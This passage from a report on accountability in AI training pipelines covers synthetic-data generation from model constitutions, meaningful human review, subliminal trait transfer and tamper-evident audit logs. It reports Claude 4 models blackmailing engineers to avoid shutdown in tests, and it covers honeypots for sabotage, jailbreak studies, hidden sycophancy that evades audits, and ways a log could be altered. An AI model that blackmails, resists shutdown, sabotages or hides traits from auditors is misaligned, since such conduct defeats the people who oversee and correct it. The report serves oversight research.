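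Companies' practices differ partly because nobody has settled what a good model spec looks like. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world now publish model specs but have had little independent guidance on writing them.

### Six steps of a real pipeline

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of turning a constitution into training data. The researchers wanted to fix a serious fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. They attributed this mostly to gaps in safety training. Their best remedy was a small set of conversations they called "difficult advice," in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight,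 and the assistant helps the user think it through. The researchers deliberately made these conversations quite different from the tests, which put the AI itself in the dilemma.

They made the conversations in six steps:

1. **Split up the constitution.** The researchers chose the document and gave Claude a summary of the fault, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude listed the constitutional principles that seemed relevant.
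2. **Invent scenarios.** The researchers asked for difficult problems with moderately high stakes. Claude came up with types of request for each principle, and then with scenarios, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. **Draft the prompts.** The researchers chose which Claude model to use. Claude wrote the user's message and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.
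4. **Improve the prompts.** A person wrote guidance on what was wrong with earlier prompts. Claude reviewed each draft and rewrote it.
5. **Draft the response.** The researchers wrote a hidden instruction that encouraged answers in line with the constitution. Claude wrote the answer.
6. **Rewrite the response.** The researchers decided which section of the constitution to show a new instance of Claude. That instance reviewed the whole conversation and rewrote the answer to fit the section as closely as possible.

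Claude wrote every sentence of the finished conversations. The researchers decided only what it should write, which model to use and what standard to apply.

Kutasov and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 as the generator over the more capable Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehavior they were trying to remove. This was sensible, since a generator may well reproduce its own faults in the data. In their appendix, however, they say only that they used "the frontier model at the time" for each step, so someone who read only that line might guess that they used Opus 4.

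The guidance for improving prompts is the clearest trace of a person's judgment in the pipeline. It is in the first person ("issues I have"), and whoever wrote it had evidently read many examples. The writer complained that too many system prompts began with "You are" and too many claimed the model had tools that it could see were missing. The writer also found the users unconvincing because they said "Hi there," introduced themselves by name, and wrote long, well-organized messages, while real people tend to dump information or ask a question with little context. The instructions also covered what to keep, including goals that "a poorly aligned model" could misinterpret. Kutasov and colleagues don't say which of the article's eleven named authors wrote the guidance.

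The hidden instructions are harder to discover from the data because they don't appear in the finished conversations. The researchers added them when Claude wrote its answers and deleted them before training, so the new model would learn to answer that way without a reminder. For difficult advice, the instruction included the part of the constitution on safety. The team had already compared several instructions on another dataset, and the best one combined several themes and involved substantial moral choices. In a few sentences, it told Claude to be open about uncertainty, to avoid deception, and to argue loudly against unjust rules while "ultimately defaulting to humans to make the final decision."

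The team also tested an instruction that told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Training the model with that instruction placed before well-behaved answers reduced misbehavior even more. An auditor who found the instruction without an explanation could easily mistake it for sabotage.

Kutasov and colleagues include one randomly chosen difficult-advice conversation. The user is in charge of cybersecurity for a regional power grid. Staff currently have to approve any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network's capacity, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The user asks whether to raise the threshold. Claude declines to name a number, says the decision should involve the operations teams, senior leadership and possibly regulators, and suggests ways to speed up approval. The pipeline could produce this answer without anyone at Anthropic having an opinion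 about power grids. The answer's deference to human decision-makers fits the constitution's emphasis on oversight, which the pipeline brought in again when Claude drafted and rewrote the answer. An investigator looking for the human decision behind the answer should look at the constitution and its use in the pipeline, rather than for someone who approved this particular conversation.

### Ranking decisions by their effects

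In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a process, repeat the rest, and compare the results. Kutasov and colleagues did this by training versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets. They measured how often each version misbehaved across three honeypot tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame a person for a crime.

They had first tried a more direct approach, with Claude-written scenarios much like the tests. A judge model removed the conversations in which the assistant gave in to temptation, leaving about 10,000. They then added hidden instructions, and finally more data. The results can be set beside those for difficult advice:

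| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered by a judge model | 15% |
| The same, with the best hidden instruction | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, all six steps | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without the prompt rewrite | 2% |
| Difficult advice without the response rewrite | 19% |

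Every conversation that passed the judge model's filter showed the assistant doing the right thing, but training on them lowered the rate by only seven percentage points. Filtering by the score of Anthropic's preference model worked even worse. Better instructions for writing the answers helped much more, apparently because the assistant then explained its ethical reasons instead of just ignoring the temptation.

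In the difficult-advice pipeline, the final rewrite mattered far more than any other step. Without it, training on the data was barely better than no extra training. People came up with the idea of adding this step, chose what Claude should consult, and wrote a short request to improve the answer. The prompt rewrite had the most detailed human guidance, but dropping it made a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The amount a person writes at a step is therefore a poor guide to how much the step matters.

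These results don't give a ranking that holds for every pipeline, because a decision that is crucial in one may matter little in another. The hidden instruction made a large difference with the test-like scenarios. In the difficult-advice pipeline, the rate was 19% when the team removed the final rewrite, even though Claude still had a hidden instruction. The two datasets differed in content and size, so the reason for the different results isn't clear. The team also reports no ablation of the choice of generator, the principles or the scenarios, any of which might have mattered as much as the rewrite.

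The choice of test also belongs on the list of decisions, because the ranking of all the others depends on it. On the honeypots alone, the largest set of test-like scenarios did as well as difficult advice, though it needed 28 times as much data. On a broader automated assessment, the model trained on difficult advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training. Training on scenarios so close to the tests had made the tests less informative.

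### Choices outside the six steps

Besides the difficult-advice conversations, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, split them into several thousand subtypes, wrote drafts, and then reviewed and rewrote them. The instructions for this work contain many small decisions: some documents should criticize the constitution, none should quote Claude behaving badly, and names the generator overuses, such as Chen, Johnson and Sarah, are forbidden.

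The instructions for rewriting these documents tell Claude that, in ambiguous situations, "it is often worse to refuse to participate." This is a decision about how cautious an AI should be, but it appears in the middle of editing advice, so someone looking only for decisions labeled as policy would probably miss it. An investigator would want to know about it if a later model turned out to be too willing to help with something.

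The mix and amount of data were also decisions. Training on more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some fictional stories, cut the blackmail rate in one set of tests from over 60% to 25%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, so stopping anywhere in that range was a choice to give up some improvement, whatever the reason. In reinforcement learning, the team left the users' requests unchanged but added tool descriptions, which the model didn't need, and more varied system prompts. Performance on the honeypots then improved faster. It would be hard to guess from the added text alone that it had anything to do with blackmail.

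### When one model does nearly everything

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, adapted this method and delegated more of it. To make small models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, they trained small add-ons that change a model's behavior instead of retraining the whole model. Claude Opus 5 extracted principles from the constitution, invented scenarios, drafted advice conversations and stories, rewrote the prompts, and scored the results. The pipeline produced about 18,000 documents. In their outline, Claude writes the response again with the relevant section of the constitution in view, but does no separate rewrite afterward. Kutasov and colleagues had predicted that newer models might be able to combine those two steps.

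Because Opus 5 does every step, a blind spot can lead it to write a mistake, leave it in when revising, and then give it a good score. Kutasov and colleagues had a similar problem with their preference model, which they thought was, like Claude, poorly calibrated on how to behave in these scenarios. Scoring with a different model might help, though two models from the same company could easily share a fault.

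People still made some of the most important decisions. Lowet and Kurzeja first trained add-ons on blocked and successful jailbreaks, found that the add-ons worked poorly on new attacks, and switched to examples of ethical behavior. They chose Opus 5 because Anthropic had called it its "most aligned" model, so the choice rested on the company's own assessment. They decided the training text should not mention Claude or Anthropic. For the jailbreak tests, they chose another Claude model as the grader, set the score at which an attack counted as successful, and checked a subset of the grades by hand.

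The researchers' cleverest decision was to run almost the same pipeline again, replacing the constitution with a handbook on careful work that another Claude model had written and that contained nothing about values. Add-ons trained on the handbook made the models easier to jailbreak, while those trained on the constitution made them harder. This is good evidence that the choice of document mattered, and not just the extra training on well-written text. The experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

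Lowet and Kurzeja then subtracted the effect of the handbook from the effect of the constitution. For one kind of add-on, the model's new weights are

W + α(C − K)

where W stands for the original weights, C for the change learned from the constitution data, K for the change learned from the handbook data, and α for a strength that people can adjust while the model is in use. At α = 1, add-ons of this type blocked about 30 percentage points more of the attacks that unfold over several messages. But they also raised the rate at which the model refused harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. Someone has to decide how much of one to accept for the other, possibly long after training has ended. If an operator turned α down to reduce complaints about refusals, the training data and the constitution would look exactly as they did before.

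### A list to use on other pipelines

Most constitution-driven training is likely to involve the same decision points, although developers may combine some of them or repeat them. In the table, "seeds" are the topics and scenarios a generator starts from, not the random numbers used by image generators.

| Decision point | What someone has to choose | Documented example |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the constitution | The document and version, who can change it, and which sections to use | Lowet and Kurzeja replaced the constitution with a handbook, and the models became easier to jailbreak |
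| Seeds | The fault to address, and the principles and scenarios to start from | Kutasov and colleagues described the fault and let Claude find the relevant principles |
| Generator | The model that writes the data, and the evidence that it behaves well | Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Claude Opus 4 |
| Prompts | Instructions for drafting and rewriting, including any deleted before training | Leaving out the final rewrite raised misalignment from about 1% to 19% |
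| Filters | What to discard, which judge model decides, and the cutoff | A judge model's filter lowered misalignment from 22% to 15% |
| Reward signals | What reinforcement learning should reward, and who or what gives the score | Bai and colleagues limited the judge's confidence to between 40% and 60% |
| Data mix | The kinds of data and the amount of each | Adding unneeded tools and more varied system prompts sped up improvement on honeypot tests |
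| Stopping | When to stop adding data or training the model | Blackmail was still falling at 350 million tokens of documents |
| Release | Which tests to rely on, which version to release, and what operators can adjust later | The strength α trades resistance to jailbreaks against refusals of harmless requests |

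## Judging whether a human decision was meaningful

An auditor can see from a name beside every decision point who was formally in charge, but not whether that person decided anything. Suppose two developers keep identical entries in which a manager approves a cutoff of 7 for the judge model. At one company, the manager looked at which conversations cutoffs of 5, 7 and 9 would discard and asked a pharmacist about the borderline cases. At the other, the manager clicked a button half a minute after an AI agent proposed the number.

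Copyright law requires only slight creativity, which is too weak a test to distinguish between these managers. Data protection law is a better place to start because it has dealt with companies that put a person at the end of an automated process mainly for show.

### The legal test

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Article 22 doesn't cover most training decisions, such as choosing a judge model's rubric, because they aren't about a particular person. It is still useful here because regulators and courts have had to work out what "solely" means.

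European regulators adopted guidance in 2018 stating that a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The regulators also tell companies to record how far people are involved and at what stage, which is close to asking for a decision record.

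In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose software predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Similarly, if a training pipeline discards everything a judge model scores below 7 and an engineer approves the rest unread, the judge model's scores determine the selection. The human decisions worth examining are the choice of rubric and cutoff, since the engineer's approval adds very little human judgment.

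The same year, an Amsterdam appeals court heard a case from drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown that its staff's review was much more than symbolic. Such rulings are few, and *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes a complaint about "scarce precedents" in the EU and national courts. The authority released its final guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance requires reviewers to weigh all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm never received.

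Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Act also made automated decisions easier to use, replacing a general prohibition that had narrow exceptions with a more permissive system of safeguards from February 5, 2026. According to the legal publisher Chambers, British employers must ensure that human involvement is active and genuine, comes before the decision takes effect, and includes the authority to change the outcome.

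Companies don't always follow the rule. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, looked at how more than 30 employers used automated tools in recruitment. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the regulator found that employers often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight.

### Tracking and tracing

The legal test assumes that a person looks at each decision. Nobody can do that for two million synthetic conversations, so an auditor also needs a test for the control people exercise by designing a system.

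*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for meaningful human control. The paper grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons. **Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. **Tracing** requires at least one person in the chain of design and operation to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results.

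Tracking is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. If a pharmacist had told the team leader that a warm tone encourages patients to improvise with their doses, would the rubric have changed? And would the new rubric have changed the model? A developer can test the second question by experiment. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, for example, the judge model's filter gave people much less control over misbehavior than the hidden instructions did.

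Tracing fails when knowledge and authority belong to different people. An engineer may know that the generator tends to flatter users, while the manager who approves the data has never heard of the problem. The company could then list many well-informed people and many responsible ones, but no one who was both. This gap seems likely to widen as AI takes over more of the technical work.

Both conditions come in degrees, and the philosophers set no threshold at which control becomes meaningful. A developer could also misuse the tracking condition by citing its constitution and claiming that the whole pipeline responds to its values. An auditor should ask for evidence that changing the constitution changes the model. Lowet and Kurzeja showed such an effect when they replaced the constitution with a handbook.

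### Six questions for the auditor

The legal and philosophical tests overlap enough to combine. The examples below apply them to the team leader who read fifty conversations and rewrote the rubric to favor warmth.

| Element | Question | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Had the company given this person the right to decide? | A written delegation that names the team leader as owner of the rubric |
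| Competence | Could they judge the matter, alone or with advice? | Medical training, or a pharmacist's comments |
| Information | Did they see the relevant facts, or only the system's summary? | Conversations scored under both rubrics, and the generator's known faults |
| Time | Was there enough of it for the work they claim? | Logs showing several hours of reading before the approval |
| Real alternatives | Could they have chosen something else at a tolerable cost? | The old rubric still in working order, and a deadline that could move |
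| Power to change the outcome | Would a refusal have taken effect? | Training that waited for approval, or an earlier refusal that stopped a run |

Authority and power are easy to confuse, but a safety reviewer may have the formal authority to reject a dataset and little power to affect the outcome because the training run has already started. If a person lacks either one, the decision was not really theirs, however carefully they thought about it. An auditor who ignores this may blame someone who was only nominally in charge. The other four elements are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough should depend on the stakes.

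By this test, the team leader made a meaningful decision. They had authority, an alternative and the power to act, and they had read at least some of the data. They lacked competence in medicine and turned down the offer of help, but a decision can be meaningful without being good. It is meaningful if an auditor can fairly criticize it as the person's own.

### How well people check AI output

Even a reviewer with all six advantages may agree with a machine too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias persists with new AI tools and seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable.

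In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to data review. They asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants saw each figure presented as "according to the AI" and judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the answers themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same material. Participants caught 82% of the spelling mistakes and mistyped digits, and about 77% of the figures that came from the wrong year or category. When spotting the mistake required understanding the rules for counting emissions, they caught only 31%.

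People who were skeptical of AI did better than enthusiasts. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. The half of participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer incorrect figures, but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. Judging whether a reply is honest in the sense a constitution intends is probably more like applying the emissions rules than spotting a typo. But the participants were crowd workers who spent under a minute on most tables, and an expert might do much better.

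*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was sound. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and automation bias may account for only part of it.

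A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians using ChatGPT-5.1. Some of them saw the system's general accuracy and a colored light rating each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The light showed the average rating from three other language models. A developer could give data reviewers a similar light, but it would still show green for faulty data if all the models shared the fault.

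Studies of image-reading software suggest that it may matter whether reviewers give their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by contrast, pathology experts gave their own estimate before they saw the AI's. They then abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but having reviewers write down their own verdict before they see the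 judge model's score would take little effort, and the record would then also show how often they changed their minds.

Automation bias isn't universal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence of bias was much weaker for experts doing something like their real job. This is a good reason to expect more from a developer's staff than from crowd workers, provided the company gives its staff enough time to do the job.

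### How developers check synthetic data

The interviews by Kapania and colleagues suggest that companies often put scaling up generation ahead of validation. One practitioner who built automated safety tests said that people didn't want to do validation "because of the urgency associated with everything." Staff hoped to deal with quality later.

Members of the same team eyeballed the data differently, so their results were hard to compare. One team used the generator's own confidence scores to judge its output, treating items above 90% as high quality, and the practitioner who described this acknowledged that it was circular. A few teams did better by bringing in doctors or trust-and-safety professionals for small studies, or by training a model on a small batch to see the effect.

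Eyeballing the data finds some faults. One practitioner wanted a variety of prompts about cultural stereotypes and noticed that "all the responses were about tacos." A single example mentioning Mexican food had overridden the other instructions. Another practitioner, who had asked for synonyms of test prompts, realized that a word like "red" could lead the generator toward blood or politics, but did not know whether the data contained such things.

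Teams gave little thought to choosing the generator and took whichever model was available, affordable or newest. For safety work, many preferred models they believed were "unaligned," because a well-behaved model would refuse to write offensive test material. Some also used such models to create data for teaching another model to respond safely. Teams rarely documented any of this, sometimes because they thought the code or prompts were enough documentation. One team described several failed attempts to keep better records, which hadn't fit with how fast it worked.

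Judged by the six questions, these practitioners mostly had authority and at least some competence, but they lacked time and often the information that more time would have given them.

### What a clean sample proves

A reviewer who reads only part of a dataset can still support a definite claim about the whole. Suppose someone reads 300 conversations chosen at random from 10,000 and finds no defect. If a share *p* of the dataset were defective, the chance of a clean sample would be about

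(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

At *p* = 1%, this is about 5%. With 95% confidence, then, the defect rate is at most about 1%, which still allows 100 bad conversations. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound after a clean sample is 3 divided by the number of reviews, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews. At five minutes each, the reviewer needs 25 hours for the looser bound and 250 for the tighter one. (When the dataset has only 10,000 items, about 2,600 reviews would be enough for a bound of 0.1%, because the reviewer has then read a large share of it.)

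For large datasets, the upper bound on the defect rate depends on how many conversations someone reads and very little on the dataset's size. If someone reads 200 conversations out of two million and finds no defects, the bound is 1.5%, which still allows for up to 30,000 defective conversations.

The calculation assumes that the sample is random. It gives no bound if the reviewer reads only the first few hundred items or picks the ones that look interesting. Even a random sample may miss a rare topic. If 20 of the 10,000 conversations concern missed doses, a sample of 300 is more likely than not to contain none of them. A developer that cares about medication should draw a separate sample of medical conversations.

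It also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every defect, which is much harder to believe. If the reviewer catches a share *s* of the defects they see, the bound after *n* clean reviews becomes roughly

3 / (*s* × *n*)

If reviewers catch only 31% of faults, the rate Beck and colleagues measured for rule-based errors, 300 clean reviews are consistent with a defect rate of up to about 3.2%, or 320 conversations. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 970 clean reviews and 81 hours. The 31% rate comes from emissions tables and may be wrong for other material, but a developer can measure its own reviewers by inserting conversations with known faults and counting how many they catch. This would also help an auditor tell whether a reviewer who has never rejected anything had excellent data or wasn't reading it.

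A useful sign-off would state all of this. A reviewer might write, "I read 300 of the 10,000 conversations, chosen at random from the final version, looking for unsafe medical advice. I found none, and I caught 16 of the 20 faulty conversations that a colleague had planted." From this, an auditor can calculate an upper bound of a little over 1% on the share of conversations with unsafe medical advice. An auditor can't calculate any bound from "Dataset reviewed and approved", no matter who signs it.

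### Faults that no reader can find

If *s* is zero, no number of reviews produces a bound. It can be zero even with an excellent reviewer, because some faults do not appear in any individual item.

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a model can pick up traits from the model that generated its training data, even when the data look unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They gave a generator a system prompt such as "You love owls" and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a properly formatted list, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the system prompt. They trained a control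 student on numbers from a generator that had no system prompt.

When the generator's prompt favored Donald Trump, a student model built on Qwen named Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. In a check on numbers from the animal experiments, a simple classifier barely distinguished the generator's lists from the control lists, scoring 0.53 where guessing gives 0.5.

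Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose the generator and the student start from the same weights, and a small change Δ_G gave the generator its trait. Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small training step on the generator's output changes the student's weights by some Δ_S such that

Δ_S · Δ_G ≥ 0

The student moves toward the generator or sideways, never away from it, whatever the text is about. The proof covers only a single step, so experiments have to show what happens over a full training run.

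In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found one way the trait can be transmitted. They replaced a generator's numbers with random ones that matched only how often it used each number. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another model family. If the signal is in the frequencies, someone could read every list and find nothing wrong with any of them.

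The effect is uneven, and its importance for real training is disputed. van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in one model, Ministral, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their generator's preferred animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their experiments, it vanished when they trained the full model and mostly disappeared when the student's system prompt changed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues produced it with full training, but only in a 160-million-parameter model. Most of these experiments use harmless preferences and small models. But Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misalignment, so the possibility is worth guarding against even if it is uncommon.

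### Why the generator's identity matters

How much a student inherits depends heavily on how closely it is related to the generator. Tang and colleagues counted the runs in which a student's preference ended up stronger than that of every control:

| Relationship of generator and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
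| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. A Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on these sequences named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student trained on them did so in only a few percent.

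The same dataset can therefore be risky for one model and nearly harmless for another, and no one can tell which from its contents. Developers often use their own models to train later ones, so the generator and the model being trained are often closely related. Kutasov and colleagues, for instance, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on data that the same model had written. Nobody has shown that subliminal learning affected their results, but the possibility is another reason for their care in choosing a generator. It also makes writing safety data with "unaligned" models look riskier, at least when the generator is related to the model being trained.

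Judge models need the same attention. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), student models wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge model that had been told to love a certain animal scored what they wrote. The students never saw any text from the judge. Their preferences still shifted toward the judge's animal in 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, task and animal, though the shifts were small and rarely changed the students' answers. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. In 12 further tests with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive replies, the judge's preference affected the students' answers in four. Someone who read all the training text from such a run would see only the student's own writing.

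Some tests of the finished model can help. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find an inherited trait without knowing what to look for. The researchers fine-tune one base model separately on several datasets from the same generator and compare how its weights change. The changes due to the task vary between datasets, while those due to the trait stay nearly constant, so the researchers look for the most consistent direction of change. They then exaggerate the change in that direction and see what the model starts talking about. The method recovered animal preferences, but it works only if the investigator knows which datasets share a generator.

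No test so far has detected certain other traits. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained student models on a generator that tended to agree with users even when they were wrong, after excluding words of agreement and correction from the training signal. The students still acquired about 63% of the tendency, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it in two model families. Madl concludes that the best remaining protection against such behavior is knowing the training pipeline's history.

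That history has to include more than the generator's name. In most of these experiments, the generator was an ordinary model and its trait came entirely from a system prompt, which the researchers left out of the training data. Kutasov and colleagues also deleted their hidden instructions before training, though for a good purpose. An auditor who knew only which model wrote the data would have missed the cause in both cases.

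A clean behavioral test of the generator is not quite enough either. Tang and colleagues found that two generators with about equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how their own training documents had expressed the preference. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), traits that reached a first student model faded only slowly as each student trained the next. A developer should therefore record the exact versions of all generator and judge models, their prompts, and which earlier models helped train them.

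## Writing the record

Software can automatically record much of this history, including model versions, prompts, scores and dates. People have to write down their own reasons, ideally on the day of the decision, as courts prefer. Researchers have designed logs that show who approved a change and how each training item was produced, and software engineers have a short standard form for explaining a design choice. A developer that trains on synthetic data needs written reasons to explain its decisions, and logs to make those reasons easier to check.

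### Why a summary at release is not enough

Researchers proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018 and model cards in 2019. A model card covers a model's purpose, test results and limitations, but many cards contain little detail. *ES-Trace* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 60,000 model cards, of which only 16.8% had a section on ethics. It recommends that auditors start with a card and follow its links to other documents.

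Even a complete card would not show who changed what. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that developers often compile these documents by hand from internal notes, and that the result describes a model at one moment, typically its release. Suppose a developer rewrote its judge model's rubric three times before a release in May. The card would describe the last version at best, and it would read the same whether someone had tested that version for a week or picked it in a hurry. Cards also go out of date because, according to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), developers rarely update their documentation when they adjust a model's training or add a safety measure.

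### The audit trail

Ojewale and colleagues, computer scientists at Brown University, propose that developers instead keep an audit trail, a chronological log that exposes tampering and links technical events to the people who approved them. In their hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators have to search experiment logs, configuration files and emails to learn which version of the model was running, which prompts it used and who had approved them.

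The design has three layers:

- **Capture.** Small pieces of code attached to the developer's tools write an entry whenever something happens, such as the start of a training run or the end of a test. They add the code version, dataset version and settings. People write entries for their own decisions.
- **Store.** All entries go into one log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
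- **Use.** Auditors check that nobody has altered the log, pull out every entry about a particular model or dataset, compare versions, and export what they need as evidence.

People can enter approvals, waivers and attestations. An approval authorizes something, such as the use of a dataset. A waiver allows an exception to the rules for a limited time or purpose. In an attestation, someone vouches that a statement is true, for example that the tests are complete. In the medication case, the team leader would enter an approval for the new rubric. If company rules required a pharmacist to check medical data, whoever excused the team from this check would have to enter a waiver under their own name. Waivers may be the most useful entries for an investigator, because a skipped check otherwise tends to leave no trace.

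Every entry has the same core fields: an ID, the time, the system and actor it came from, the type of event, the IDs of the model, dataset and deployment, a space for details, two hashes, and an optional digital signature. An entry for a human decision also includes the owner, the reason, the scope, any conditions, and links to evidence. Companies or regulators can add rules, such as requiring a logged approval before a model is used. A similar rule could block a training run until someone has approved its data.

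The hashes expose tampering. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. The log calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the word "GENESIS" instead. The hashes in this example are invented and only four characters long:

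| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 10, evaluation: team leader reads 50 conversations | GENESIS | 7a2c |
| 2 | March 12, approval: team leader adopts new rubric, no pharmacist consulted | 7a2c | 5d19 |
| 3 | March 13, training run starts with new rubric | 5d19 | c3f8 |

In June, after the model has given dangerous advice, someone changes entry 2 to "pharmacist consulted." When an auditor recalculates the hashes, entry 2 gives e07b instead of 5d19. The editor could replace the stored hash with e07b, but entry 3 would still contain 5d19. Correcting that would change entry 3's hash, so the editor would have to recalculate every hash from there to the end of the log.

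Someone with full control of the file can alter the log so that it still passes the check. They can also delete the last few entries without breaking the chain. The protection therefore depends on someone keeping a copy of a recent hash out of the editor's reach. An auditor who wrote down the hash c3f8 in March would notice either change. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and outside timestamping services for this purpose. Hashes can't reveal that an entry was false when someone wrote it.

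To show that the design is feasible, Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source Python library. It attaches to a common training program with a line or two of code, and people record approvals by answering questions on the command line. The library is a proof of concept that covers only part of the design and leaves confidentiality to whoever installs it. It has not shown whether real developers and auditors would use such a log well. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes a later ledger of the same kind and tests of how much it slows a system down and whether it detects tampering.

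Ojewale and colleagues also acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. If the medical advice got worse after March 13, the log can show that the new rubric came first, but something else that changed that week might have caused the decline.

The design's decision entries also have no separate fields for the options someone rejected, the objections they heard or the result they expected. People could put these under "details," but they often leave out information that has no specific field.

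### Tracing each item to its source

An audit trail follows models and datasets, whereas an investigator may need to know where a single conversation came from. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, set out what they call a provenance contract, a minimum that developers should store about every synthetic item. They argue that nobody can check a claim about how a source affected a model's behavior unless the developer has preserved every link in this chain:

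z → x → m → r → b

Here z is the source, such as a scenario or a line of the constitution, and x is the training item generated from it. The manifest m is the fixed list of items that entered a training run, r is that run, and b is the behavior someone observed.

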